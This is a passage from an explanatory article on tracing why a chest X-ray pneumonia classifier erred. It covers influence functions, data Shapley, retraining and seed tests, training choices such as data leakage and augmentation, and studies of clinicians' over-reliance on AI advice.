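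*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes a less demanding remedy, though it still describes shortcut learning as an open problem. A network that uses drains as a shortcut is overconfident about pneumothorax in one group and underconfident in the other, so the method adjusts each group's scores to remove the effect of the difference in prevalence. It outperformed the alternatives in tests on pneumothorax, but developers still have to know which shortcut to correct for.

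### Finding the training films behind one output

An investigator can also start from the disputed film and look for the training films that shaped its score. The simplest way is to inspect the 20 or so training films closest to it in the network's feature space. If most of them are labelled pneumonia but show heart failure, wrong labels are a likely cause. If they share a marker, a shortcut is more likely. If even the closest film is unusually far away, the training data may lack similar patients.

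Neighbours are films that the network represents similarly, but they did not necessarily affect the score. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) give an example from handwritten digits. One training image of a 7 made the model worse at recognising another 7 because the two images were very different to the model, so a search for similar images would have missed the training image that caused the harm.

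Koh and Liang instead estimate how the loss on one film would change if a training film had counted slightly more. For a score *p*, the loss is −ln *p* if the film's label is positive and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is negative. The calculation for a training film *t* and a disputed film *d* has three steps:

1. Find the gradient ∇*L*(*t*), which describes how the loss on *t* changes with each of the network's weights. Counting *t* more heavily moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
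2. Multiply by the inverse of the Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training films as a whole resist each change in the weights. Where they resist little, *t* moves the weights further.
3. Multiply by the gradient of the loss on *d*, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

Together these steps give the influence function:

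*I*(*t*, *d*) = −∇*L*(*d*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*t*)

If *I* is positive, training on *t* raises the loss on *d*. Removing *t* from a training set of *n* films changes that loss by about −*I*/*n*.

In an invented example, a network has one weight and one image feature, which equals 1 on both films, so each gradient is the score minus the label. The disputed film scores 0.62 but has no pneumonia, so its gradient is 0.62. A training film with a pneumonia label scores 0.30, so its gradient is −0.70. With *H* = 0.2, the influence is −0.62 × (1 / 0.2) × (−0.70) = 2.17. If there are 1,000 training films, removing this one lowers the disputed film's loss by about 0.002 and its score from 0.620 to 0.619. A single training film rarely explains an error, even in a set of only 1,000.

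For DenseNet-121, the Hessian would have an entry for every pair of weights, nearly 50 trillion in all, so software approximates the calculation without constructing the full matrix.

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced the method under the name TracIn. It follows the network through training and adds up the effect of each step that used the film *t*. In the form given by *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), with the loss on *d* as the quantity of interest, the score is

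TracIn(*t*, *d*) = Σⱼ ηⱼ ∇*L*(*d*, θⱼ) · ∇*L*(*t*, θⱼ)

θⱼ is the network's weights at step *j*, and ηⱼ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two films in the example contribute 0.01 × 0.62 × (−0.70) = −0.0043 at one step, which means the step raised the loss on the disputed film by about 0.0043. The sign is the reverse of the influence function's, so a negative total marks a harmful film. The method needs copies of the network saved during training, which a hospital won't have, and somebody must choose which copies and layers to use.

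### Trials on chest films

Both methods can also search for wrong labels without starting from a disputed film, by measuring each training film's influence on its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this self-influence is often high for mislabelled examples, because the network has to adjust specifically to fit a label that the other data contradict. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found over 80% of the wrong labels by checking the 20% of examples with the highest self-influence.

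*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that this approach assumes wrong labels are few and not systematic. Chest X-ray labels often break that assumption. If software regularly labels heart failure as pneumonia, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, so none stands out.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested influence functions on digits and chest films. For the digits, they changed the labels of 20% of the 9s to 4. A single cut-off on influence flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. For the chest films, which came from CheXpert, they changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion to negative and trained a ResNet-18 network. The films with changed labels again tended to have higher influence on the network's errors, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correctly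 labelled films.

Jørgensen and colleagues present only one misclassified chest film in detail. Of the ten training films rated most harmful to its classification, three had changed labels. They consider this better than chance because 20% of the training films had changed labels, but at that rate, ten random films would include three or more about a third of the time. The true share must have been below 20%, since only positive labels were changed, but one example is still weak evidence. They also calculated the Hessian for only the network's last layer, which may have made the estimates worse.

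Tang and colleagues had more success with pneumonia, using a different method called data Shapley. It applies the Shapley value described earlier, with the training films as the players and the classifier's accuracy as the payout. A film has a low value if adding it to various subsets of the training data tends to lower accuracy. They calculated values for 2,000 ChestX-ray14 films, and three radiologists re-read the 100 lowest, the 100 highest and 100 random ones:

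| Films | Wrong labels | Wrongly labelled pneumonia | Wrongly labelled no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lowest values | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| 100 highest values | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 100 random | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Retraining without the lowest-valued films improved accuracy on held-out films, while removing random films made little difference. All 22 wrongly labelled films with high values showed some other abnormality, so they apparently helped the classifier recognise sick patients in general. Deleting low-value films would leave these labelling errors in place, and such errors could teach a network to call any abnormal film pneumonia.

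The study was small, and Tang and colleagues retrained only a simple formula on top of a fixed network. They also measured accuracy on other films from ChestX-ray14, which the same software had labelled. If the software makes a systematic error, a correctly labelled film could therefore get a low value because its label conflicts with that error.

### Why the estimates can mislead

Koh and Liang's formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. In a simple model of handwritten digits that met these conditions, the predicted changes closely matched the real ones after single examples were removed and the model was retrained. But developers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches a minimum, and its loss can curve downwards in some directions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the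 Influence* that the standard repairs for these problems change what the formula estimates, so the result no longer matches the effect of removing an example.

The films that seem harmful can also differ by chance from one training run to the next. Networks start from random weights and see the films in random order, so the same data can produce different networks, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) emphasises. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and a newer method called TRAK gave inconsistent results when the order of the training data changed.

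In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom tested how well different methods predict the effect of removing training data. They removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then retrained the model and measured the change in the loss. Predictions from existing methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with the measured changes. Their method reached 0.96, but it requires a training process that developers can repeat exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Other accurate methods require a lot of computation. According to *TRAK* (2023), those that learn from repeated retraining need thousands of trained networks.

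Methods that score films one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If the network learns the same shortcut from 500 portable films, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the network can still learn the shortcut from the other 499.

A film that did influence the error may still lack the suspected feature. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked which sentences the methods ranked as influential. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. This may not hold for images, but an investigator should look at the top-ranked films before deciding what they have in common.

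### Retraining without the suspect films

Retraining measures the effect that the other methods try to estimate. It also works for groups of films and needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss. A fair test compares three versions of the training data:

1. All the original films.
2. The films without the suspects, which the developers choose by a written rule, such as "portable films with a pneumonia label and no visible opacity".
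3. The films without a random selection that matches the suspects in number and labels.

The random removal matters because taking out many positive films lowers the share of pneumonia films in the training data, which can lower every pneumonia score. Developers should train each version several times from different random starts. If five runs on all the films score the disputed film between 0.55 and 0.66, five runs without the suspects score it between 0.38 and 0.47, and random removal changes little, the suspects probably contributed to the error. If the suspects had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five runs without them would give the five lowest scores.

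The retrained networks should also make fewer errors on new patients of the same kind, because a change that lowers the score on one film could also make the network miss pneumonia in others. If radiologists have re-read the suspect films, correcting the labels is usually better than deleting the films, because deletion may leave too few examples of a rare kind of patient.

Retraining shows what the developers' method tends to produce from a given set of films. As Ilyas and Engstrom explain, it can't show exactly how the network already in the hospital would have behaved without those films, unless the developers can repeat the original training run exactly. If the score varies widely between runs on the same films, chance in training may have determined this patient's score. If the score stays high in every run, even after the developers have corrected the labels, filled the gaps and removed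 the suspected shortcut, they should examine their training choices next.

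## Tracing the error to training choices

Correct labels and a good mix of patients do not guarantee a sound classifier. The developers' choices in training can still make a network miss pneumonia that it could have learned to detect from the same films. Chapagai and colleagues published their full recipe for DenseNet-121, which makes the choices concrete:

| Choice | In the recipe | A change to test |
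|---|---|---|
| Split | By patient, with 76,491 films for training, 13,795 for validation and 21,834 for testing | None, if an audit confirms the split |
| Resolution | 320 × 320 pixels | 640 × 640 pixels |
| Augmentation | Mirror images, rotation up to 14.4°, zoom up to 10%, shifts up to 7%, brightness and contrast changes up to 15% | No zoom or shifts |
| Loss weights | A positive film counts up to 8 times as much as a negative one | No weights, with a new threshold |
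| Pretraining | Start from a network trained on photographs, then adjust every layer | Start from a network trained on chest films |
| Saved model | The version with the highest average AUROC over 14 findings | The version with the highest AUROC for pneumonia |

Developers use validation films to set thresholds and compare versions of a network, but do not train the network on them. Augmentation randomly alters the training films to give the network more variety. In pretraining, a network first learns another task, here recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

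### Splitting by film or by patient

A collection can contain dozens of films from one patient. If developers split the films at random, a model can score well on the test set by recognising patients from the training set, which is a form of data leakage.

How much leakage inflates the results depends on the labels. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, studied 29,083 MIMIC-CXR films from 10,479 patients. Some of their models saw only patient records, such as age and blood counts. In the data as released, all of a patient's films carried the same record and the same diagnoses, even films taken years apart. The table gives these models' F2, a relative of F1 that puts more weight on sensitivity:

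| Labels | Split by film | Split by patient | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnoses copied to all of a patient's films | 0.791 | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| Separate labels for each film, from its report | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.370 |

With the copied labels, a program scored 0.788 just by finding a training film with the same record and copying its label. Leakage added little when the labels were separate, changing image-based models' lead over flagging everyone by at most 0.002. However, those models worked from compressed summaries of the films, and a network trained on the pixels might recognise patients more easily.

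Leakage does harm by misleading developers about which model to keep, not by directly changing any score at the hospital. When Bui and colleagues split the copied-label data by film, a method that can memorise exact records reached 0.793 and plain logistic regression only 0.313. When they split it by patient, logistic regression came first, at 0.297.

Checking whether the training and test sets share patients is quick if the file names include patient numbers. *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a vision transformer trained on ChestX-ray14, reports that its training, validation and test sets share no patients and that no two of the 112,120 image files are identical. It also discloses that 442 of the test images were used in selecting the final model. They make up only 1.7% of the test set, so they can't have inflated the result much.

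Some medical image collections have the same patients in their training and test sets. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) found that 92% of the test images in one version of a popular retinal scan dataset came from people who were also in the training set. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) found shared patients in a set of 5,856 children's chest X-rays, merged the official training and test sets, and split the images again by patient.

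Merging the official training and test films can also hide a network's reliance on file properties. On the same children's films, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* trained a program on file properties alone, such as image dimensions and file size. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the official training films but 0.496, no better than chance, on the official test films. After a merge, most of the new test films come from the official training films, where file properties predict the diagnosis, so a network that detects traces of those properties would look accurate.

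### Resolution and augmentation

Rafferty and Rajan warn that shrinking films can obscure small nodules and fine lung markings, and cite evidence that larger inputs improve classification. When a typical Hanoi film is shrunk to 320 pixels, a line four pixels wide becomes about half a pixel wide.

The investigator can check whether low resolution contributed to the error before anyone retrains the network. If the panel saw an opacity on the original film, other radiologists can look for it on the 320-pixel version, mixed with other shrunken films. If they can't find it, resolution is a likely cause. Feeding a larger film to the existing network is a poor test, because the network wasn't trained on lungs at that scale.

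Augmentation can change a film so that it no longer matches its label. A shift of 7% moves the image by 22 pixels, which may push an infection at the base of the lung out of the frame while the label still says "pneumonia". Mirroring trains the network to treat both sides alike, although the heart hides more of the left lung than of the right. But with too little augmentation, the network may misread a badly rotated bedside film. Only retraining without the augmentation step can show whether it affected the result for a particular patient.

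### Loss weights for rare findings

ChestX-ray14 has about 82 films without a pneumonia label for every film with one. If every film counts equally, the positive films carry about 1.2% of the weight in the pneumonia part of the loss. Giving each positive film a weight of 82 would raise their share to half. Chapagai and colleagues capped the weight at 8, which gives the positive films about 9%.

Higher weights raise the scores but may not improve the ranking. In the tests with separated patients, Bui and colleagues found that neither weighting nor duplicating rare cases raised the average F2 by more than 0.01. Both made the predicted probabilities less accurate, raising the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) by 0.02 to 0.08. For comparison, giving every patient the average risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.08. These were simple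 classifiers using fixed features, so the result may not apply to a network trained end to end.

Bui and colleagues also chose a new threshold for each model, which can cancel much of the effect of a weight. Anyone who tests a different weight has to choose a new threshold too. Otherwise the disputed film may gain or lose its flag only because all the scores moved.

### Pretraining

Starting from a pretrained network usually helps, but the benefit depends on how much of the network is then adjusted. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* compared adjusting all the layers with adjusting only the last one in eight pretrained networks. The AUROC differed by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103. The paper argues that this choice matters more than the type of network, for which it reports a range of 0.026. But the values in its results table run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081, so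 both choices seem to matter.

Pretraining can also cause leakage. The pretraining data for RAD-DINO, a chest-film network, included 96.6% of the films that Bui and colleagues used, though not their labels. RAD-DINO did somewhat better than a network with no earlier exposure to those films. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the team could not tell how much the overlap contributed.

### Choosing the saved model by an average

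Training produces a new version of the network after each pass through the data. Chapagai and colleagues made 12 passes with all layers adjustable and kept the version from the seventh, which had the highest average AUROC on the validation films, 0.846. Pneumonia counts for one fourteenth of that average. Suppose the next version's AUROC were 0.05 lower for pneumonia and 0.005 higher for each of the other 13 findings. The average would rise by about 0.001, so the developers would keep the next version even though it is worse at detecting pneumonia.

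Choosing a version by its pneumonia AUROC alone is also a problem, because that estimate is noisy. The test set contained 276 films labelled pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the pneumonia AUROC ran from 0.757 to 0.814. The validation set is smaller, with perhaps 170 such films, so a difference of 0.01 between two versions could easily be due to chance. A developer who kept all the versions can score the disputed film with each of them in minutes. If only the chosen version misses it, the selection rule is worth examining.

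### Underspecification

Two networks can differ even when their developers made all the same choices, because training has random elements, such as the order of the films. A number called the seed determines these elements. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. These networks may still behave differently on other data. By contrast, a shortcut that improves predictions on the training data should appear in every network.

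They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed used in the last stage of training. The networks' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). A similar experiment on skin conditions was less conclusive, because accuracy varied more than expected by chance for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and with four tests that result could be luck.

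The clearest evidence that training choices affect pneumonia scores comes from *Individual predictions matter* (2019), in which Zech, Forde and Littman trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 in 50 runs that differed only in the order of the films. The AUROC for pneumonia was stable, with about 95% of the runs inside a band 0.023 wide, but the scores for individual patients were not. One film's score was higher than 48% of all pneumonia scores in one run and higher than 95% in another. On average, a film's percentile rank differed by 45 percentage points between its lowest and highest runs, though two runs picked at random would usually differ by much less than that.

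Averaging the scores of ten networks cut the relative spread for pneumonia from 0.40 to 0.13, almost exactly the √10-fold reduction expected if the runs' deviations were independent. Averaging reduces the part of an error that varies by chance between networks and leaves any part that they all share.

More recent studies also find that the seed matters, but more for some networks than for others. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, DenseNet-121's standard deviation over three seeds on children's X-rays was only 0.014 for AUROC but 0.084 for specificity. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) retrained four chest X-ray models with three new seeds each. The standard deviation of the average AUROC was at most 0.001 for two of them and 0.014 for the one most affected by the seed.

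Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks of each of several types on CheXpert. The accuracies within each type were statistically indistinguishable, although a test set of 500 films was too small to detect a difference of three percentage points. The networks still gave conflicting predictions for some films. Other films were misclassified in every run, and requiring several networks to agree did not catch those errors, which Lockfisch and colleagues attribute to biases that the networks share.

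### The retraining test

The developers can use the same idea to investigate one disputed film:

1. Train ten networks with the original recipe and ten different seeds. Set each network's threshold by the original rule.
2. Record the score and the decision for the disputed film, and for some similar films that the deployed network got right. Leave the deployed network out of the count, because its error is the reason for the test.
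3. Change one choice, such as the resolution, and train ten more networks with the same seeds.
4. Compare the number of misses, then check on new patients that the change did not simply trade misses for false alarms.

If the original recipe misses the film in nine runs and the changed recipe misses it in three, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large only about 1% of the time. For a drop from nine to seven, the figure is 29%, so that result would be weak evidence that the change had an effect.

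Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose a useful summary, the decision flip rate. It is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree about a patient. For *m* misses in *B* runs, it equals

2*m*(*B* − *m*) / (*B*(*B* − 1))

One study found that changing only a neural network's random seed could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set. The study used records of heart attack patients rather than images.

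### Nine misses in ten, and five in ten

Suppose the deployed classifier missed pneumonia in two patients, and the developers train ten new networks with the original recipe:

| Film | Runs that miss it | Decision flip rate | 95% interval for the long-run miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 9 of 10 | 0.20 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Patient B | 5 of 10 | 0.56 | 19% to 81% |

For patient B, the random seed probably decided the outcome. A network trained the same way with a different seed, and equally good on the test set, might well have flagged the film. The seed could matter because the film was so close to the threshold, which may be due to a faint opacity or a shortage of similar patients in the training data. Averaging ten networks would make the decision more consistent, but it could still be wrong.

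Patient A's film is different because nine of the ten networks missed the pneumonia. If each run were a coin toss, nine or more misses would occur about 1% of the time, so bad luck with the seed is a poor explanation. The networks have almost everything else in common, including the training films and labels, the architecture, and the 320-pixel image they received. The misses could come from a fault in the data or the architecture, or from a film that contains no visible sign of pneumonia.

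Developers need further tests to separate these explanations. If the panel found no opacity on the original film, retraining is unlikely to help. If the opacity is visible even at 320 pixels, the developers can train other types of network on the same data. The architecture is the likely cause if those networks detect the opacity. The data are the likely cause if they also miss it but networks trained on corrected labels or on more patients of this kind detect it. However, comparisons between architectures rarely change only the architecture. For ViT-B/16, Chapagai and colleagues also used a smaller learning rate and trained on 8 films at a time instead of 32.

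Deploying the one network that caught patient A's pneumonia would be a mistake, because its result on a single film shows almost nothing about how it performs on other patients.

### The cost, and what to do when the vendor holds the model

Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card, but the test requires many training runs. Ten runs of the original recipe and ten for each of four changes make 50. If each run takes eight hours, one machine needs about 17 days, and more for the 640-pixel films, which have four times as many pixels. Developers can save time by storing each film's features and retraining only the final layer. This is enough for a preliminary test of the loss weights, but not of augmentation or resolution, which affect every layer.

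A hospital that can't retrain its classifier can ask the vendor how the developers split the data, what images the network was pretrained on, and how they chose the final version. It can also ask for the disputed film's score from every version the vendor kept, including those trained with different seeds. Providing these scores requires no new training and reveals no trade secrets. They may not help much with the published DenseNet-121, since its developers used a single seed, 42.

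Public networks can stand in for the vendor's. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, publicly released their code, weights and thresholds. If several such networks give the disputed film a high pneumonia score, and covering the opacity lowers it, the film still contains the evidence at 320 pixels and the vendor can't blame the film. If they all miss the pneumonia, the result is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have trained on the same public films with the same faulty labels. A stand-in can't show which of the vendor's choices caused the error, so without the vendor's cooperation, the investigator has to record the training choices as untested.

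## Whether clinicians catch the error

A classifier's error usually affects a patient through a clinician who has also seen the film. If the clinician rejects a false alarm, the patient avoids unnecessary antibiotics, and the hospital may never learn of the error. Tests on the network can explain why the output was wrong, but not why a clinician acted on it. Because hospitals count on clinician review as a safeguard, the investigator also has to find out whether the clinician could reasonably have caught the mistake.

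### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Investigators can count both. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information.

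Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as treating a false alarm as pneumonia, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an opacity because the classifier did not flag it. Omissions may be harder to prevent. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) points out that a missing alert gives the reader no cue to look again.

Doctors who agree with a classifier's wrong output might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone does not prove automation bias. Suppose a classifier raises 100 false alarms and doctors agree with 60 of them. If the same doctors would have diagnosed pneumonia in 45 of those 60 patients anyway, the classifier changed only 15 diagnoses, although all 60 look like over-reliance in the records. Separating the 15 from the 45 requires knowing each doctor's judgement before they saw the output, and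 a patient's record may contain only the final diagnosis.

### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

In a randomized study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read short written cases (vignettes) about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause of the respiratory failure.

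Every clinician saw two vignettes without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from one of three biased models. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, the first biased model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for any diagnosis that scored above 50 out of 100.

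The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features. They marked signs of age, such as low bone density, for the pneumonia model and body fat for the heart failure model, as Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

Without AI, the clinicians made 73.0% of the judgements correctly. The table shows how this changed:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
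|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this difference was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The result is compatible with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery.

These averages understate the effect of the biased predictions, because each model was biased on only one of the three diagnoses. If accuracy on the other two did not change, accuracy on the biased diagnosis fell by about 34 points. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss was mainly in specificity. This is expected when models predict disease too often.

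Jabbour's result is more damaging to heatmaps than Chapagai and colleagues' finding that wrong flags usually have plausible maps. Jabbour's team used maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs and expected clinicians to stop trusting the model. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were practicing clinicians and younger than average. Radiologists, or doctors trained in how heatmaps work, might have done better.

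### Marked regions and example images

In 2022, a team led by Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in emergency or internal medicine. Three quarters were residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw another X-ray with the same diagnosis, which the tool had supposedly selected as similar. Radiologists wrote the advice and prepared both kinds of explanation without using a neural network.

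| Advice | Correct diagnoses with marked regions | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marked regions helped physicians more than example images when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The experiment had only 429 readings with incorrect advice, compared with 1,306 with correct advice.

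One of the films showed pulmonary edema. When the tool correctly suggested edema, 149 of 159 physicians made the right diagnosis. When it suggested pneumonia in the left lower lobe, only 10 of 54 did. Part of this gap may not be due to the advice, because the physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing it and nobody read the films without it.

The team also measured "reliance without verification", or how quickly a physician's diagnosis aligned with the advice. Quick agreement gives a high value, quick rejection a negative one, and a slow decision a value near zero. Physicians agreed faster when the advice came with marked regions than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was right, the marked regions may simply have made it easier to check. Fast agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, although decision time doesn't show whether a physician looked carefully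 at the film.

Example images resemble the explanations from prototype-based classifiers. This experiment provides no evidence that example images protect doctors from wrong advice better than marked regions do.

The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy but had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Asking doctors whether a heatmap made a difference is therefore unreliable, and opinion surveys are weak evidence that explanations prevent errors. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024), medical professionals rated Grad-CAM above LIME for coherence and trust, but the survey did not test whether either method helped them reject a wrong diagnosis.

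### Explanations in words

Language models can add a written reason to a diagnosis, such as "opacity in the right lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia". *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 films, 20 with AI advice alone, 20 with advice and a saliency map, 20 with advice and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia or edema, and was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

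Written explanations alone led participants to rely significantly too much on the model's advice. Adding a saliency map reduced this over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful format overall. The effect also depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Poor explanations helped participants reject wrong advice, while accurate descriptions of the film made wrong advice more persuasive. In one case, highly rated explanations led participants to agree with the model's wrong suggestion of bleeding into the alveoli.

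An explanation can therefore help a doctor catch an error only if it tends to be worse when the diagnosis is wrong. If it identifies the opacity correctly and only the cause is wrong, it doesn't help, and neither does a saliency map.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had them all diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached its diagnosis.

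Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis give only partial support to that conclusion:

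| Format | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with the step-by-step account than with the list, but about as often as with a single diagnosis, so seeing the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but its advantage was not significant on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

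Spitzer and colleagues took their cases from a medical journal's image quiz, and none of the images was a plain X-ray. For a pneumonia classifier, the most useful lesson is probably that the list may make readers think it includes every reasonable possibility. A screen that shows scores for 14 findings could have a similar effect, though the study did not include such a screen.

### How much experience and warnings help

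*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the clearest figures on experience, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

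Warnings don't reliably stop clinicians from following incorrect advice from an AI system. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them. They looked for injuries on X-rays of arms and hands, first alone, then with the AI's heatmap, and finally with its diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used here. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and when students looked at abnormal X-rays. Participants said they trusted the AI less by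 the end, so some of them had noticed that it performed badly. Each person saw only three examinations, which gave them little chance to learn when to trust it.

More explanation does not always help. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses, and neither trust nor accuracy consistently improved. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants agreed with wrong predictions 92% of the time when they saw which features had mattered most, compared with 77% when they saw no explanation. But each condition included only one wrong prediction, so the difference may be due to the particular patients.

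### The reference standard changes the count

All these studies count over-reliance by comparing the advice with a reference standard. If the reference is wrong, a reader who accepts correct advice can be counted as over-reliant. Baltay and colleagues measured this problem with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays. Each student read the X-rays once with an AI classifier and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers scored the same answers against the labels of a public collection and against the verdicts of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents.

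| | Public labels, 50 films | Panel, 27 films |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Accepted a wrong AI output, share of all answers | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The panel called 23 of the 50 films indeterminate, and the main analysis left them out. The classifier clearly helped the students when the public labels were the reference, but the gain was smaller with the panel's verdicts and not significant in the main analysis. Switching from the public labels to the panel's verdicts also cut measured over-reliance by half. Just over half of that fall came from removing the indeterminate films, and the rest came from changing the labels of the others.

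The kind of wrong output that the students accepted also depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate films. When the researchers excluded these films, every accepted error was a miss. When they counted the films as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms. The students' answers were the same in both analyses.

The panel is not necessarily closer to the truth, since its members' independent grades agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.18. The students had no medical training, so their rates of over-reliance don't apply to doctors. But an unreliable reference diagnosis is also a problem in studies of doctors, and probably a greater one for pneumonia, because reports, films and complete patient records often disagree about it. An investigator should therefore settle the disputed diagnosis before concluding that the doctor was over-reliant.

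### The case for clinician review

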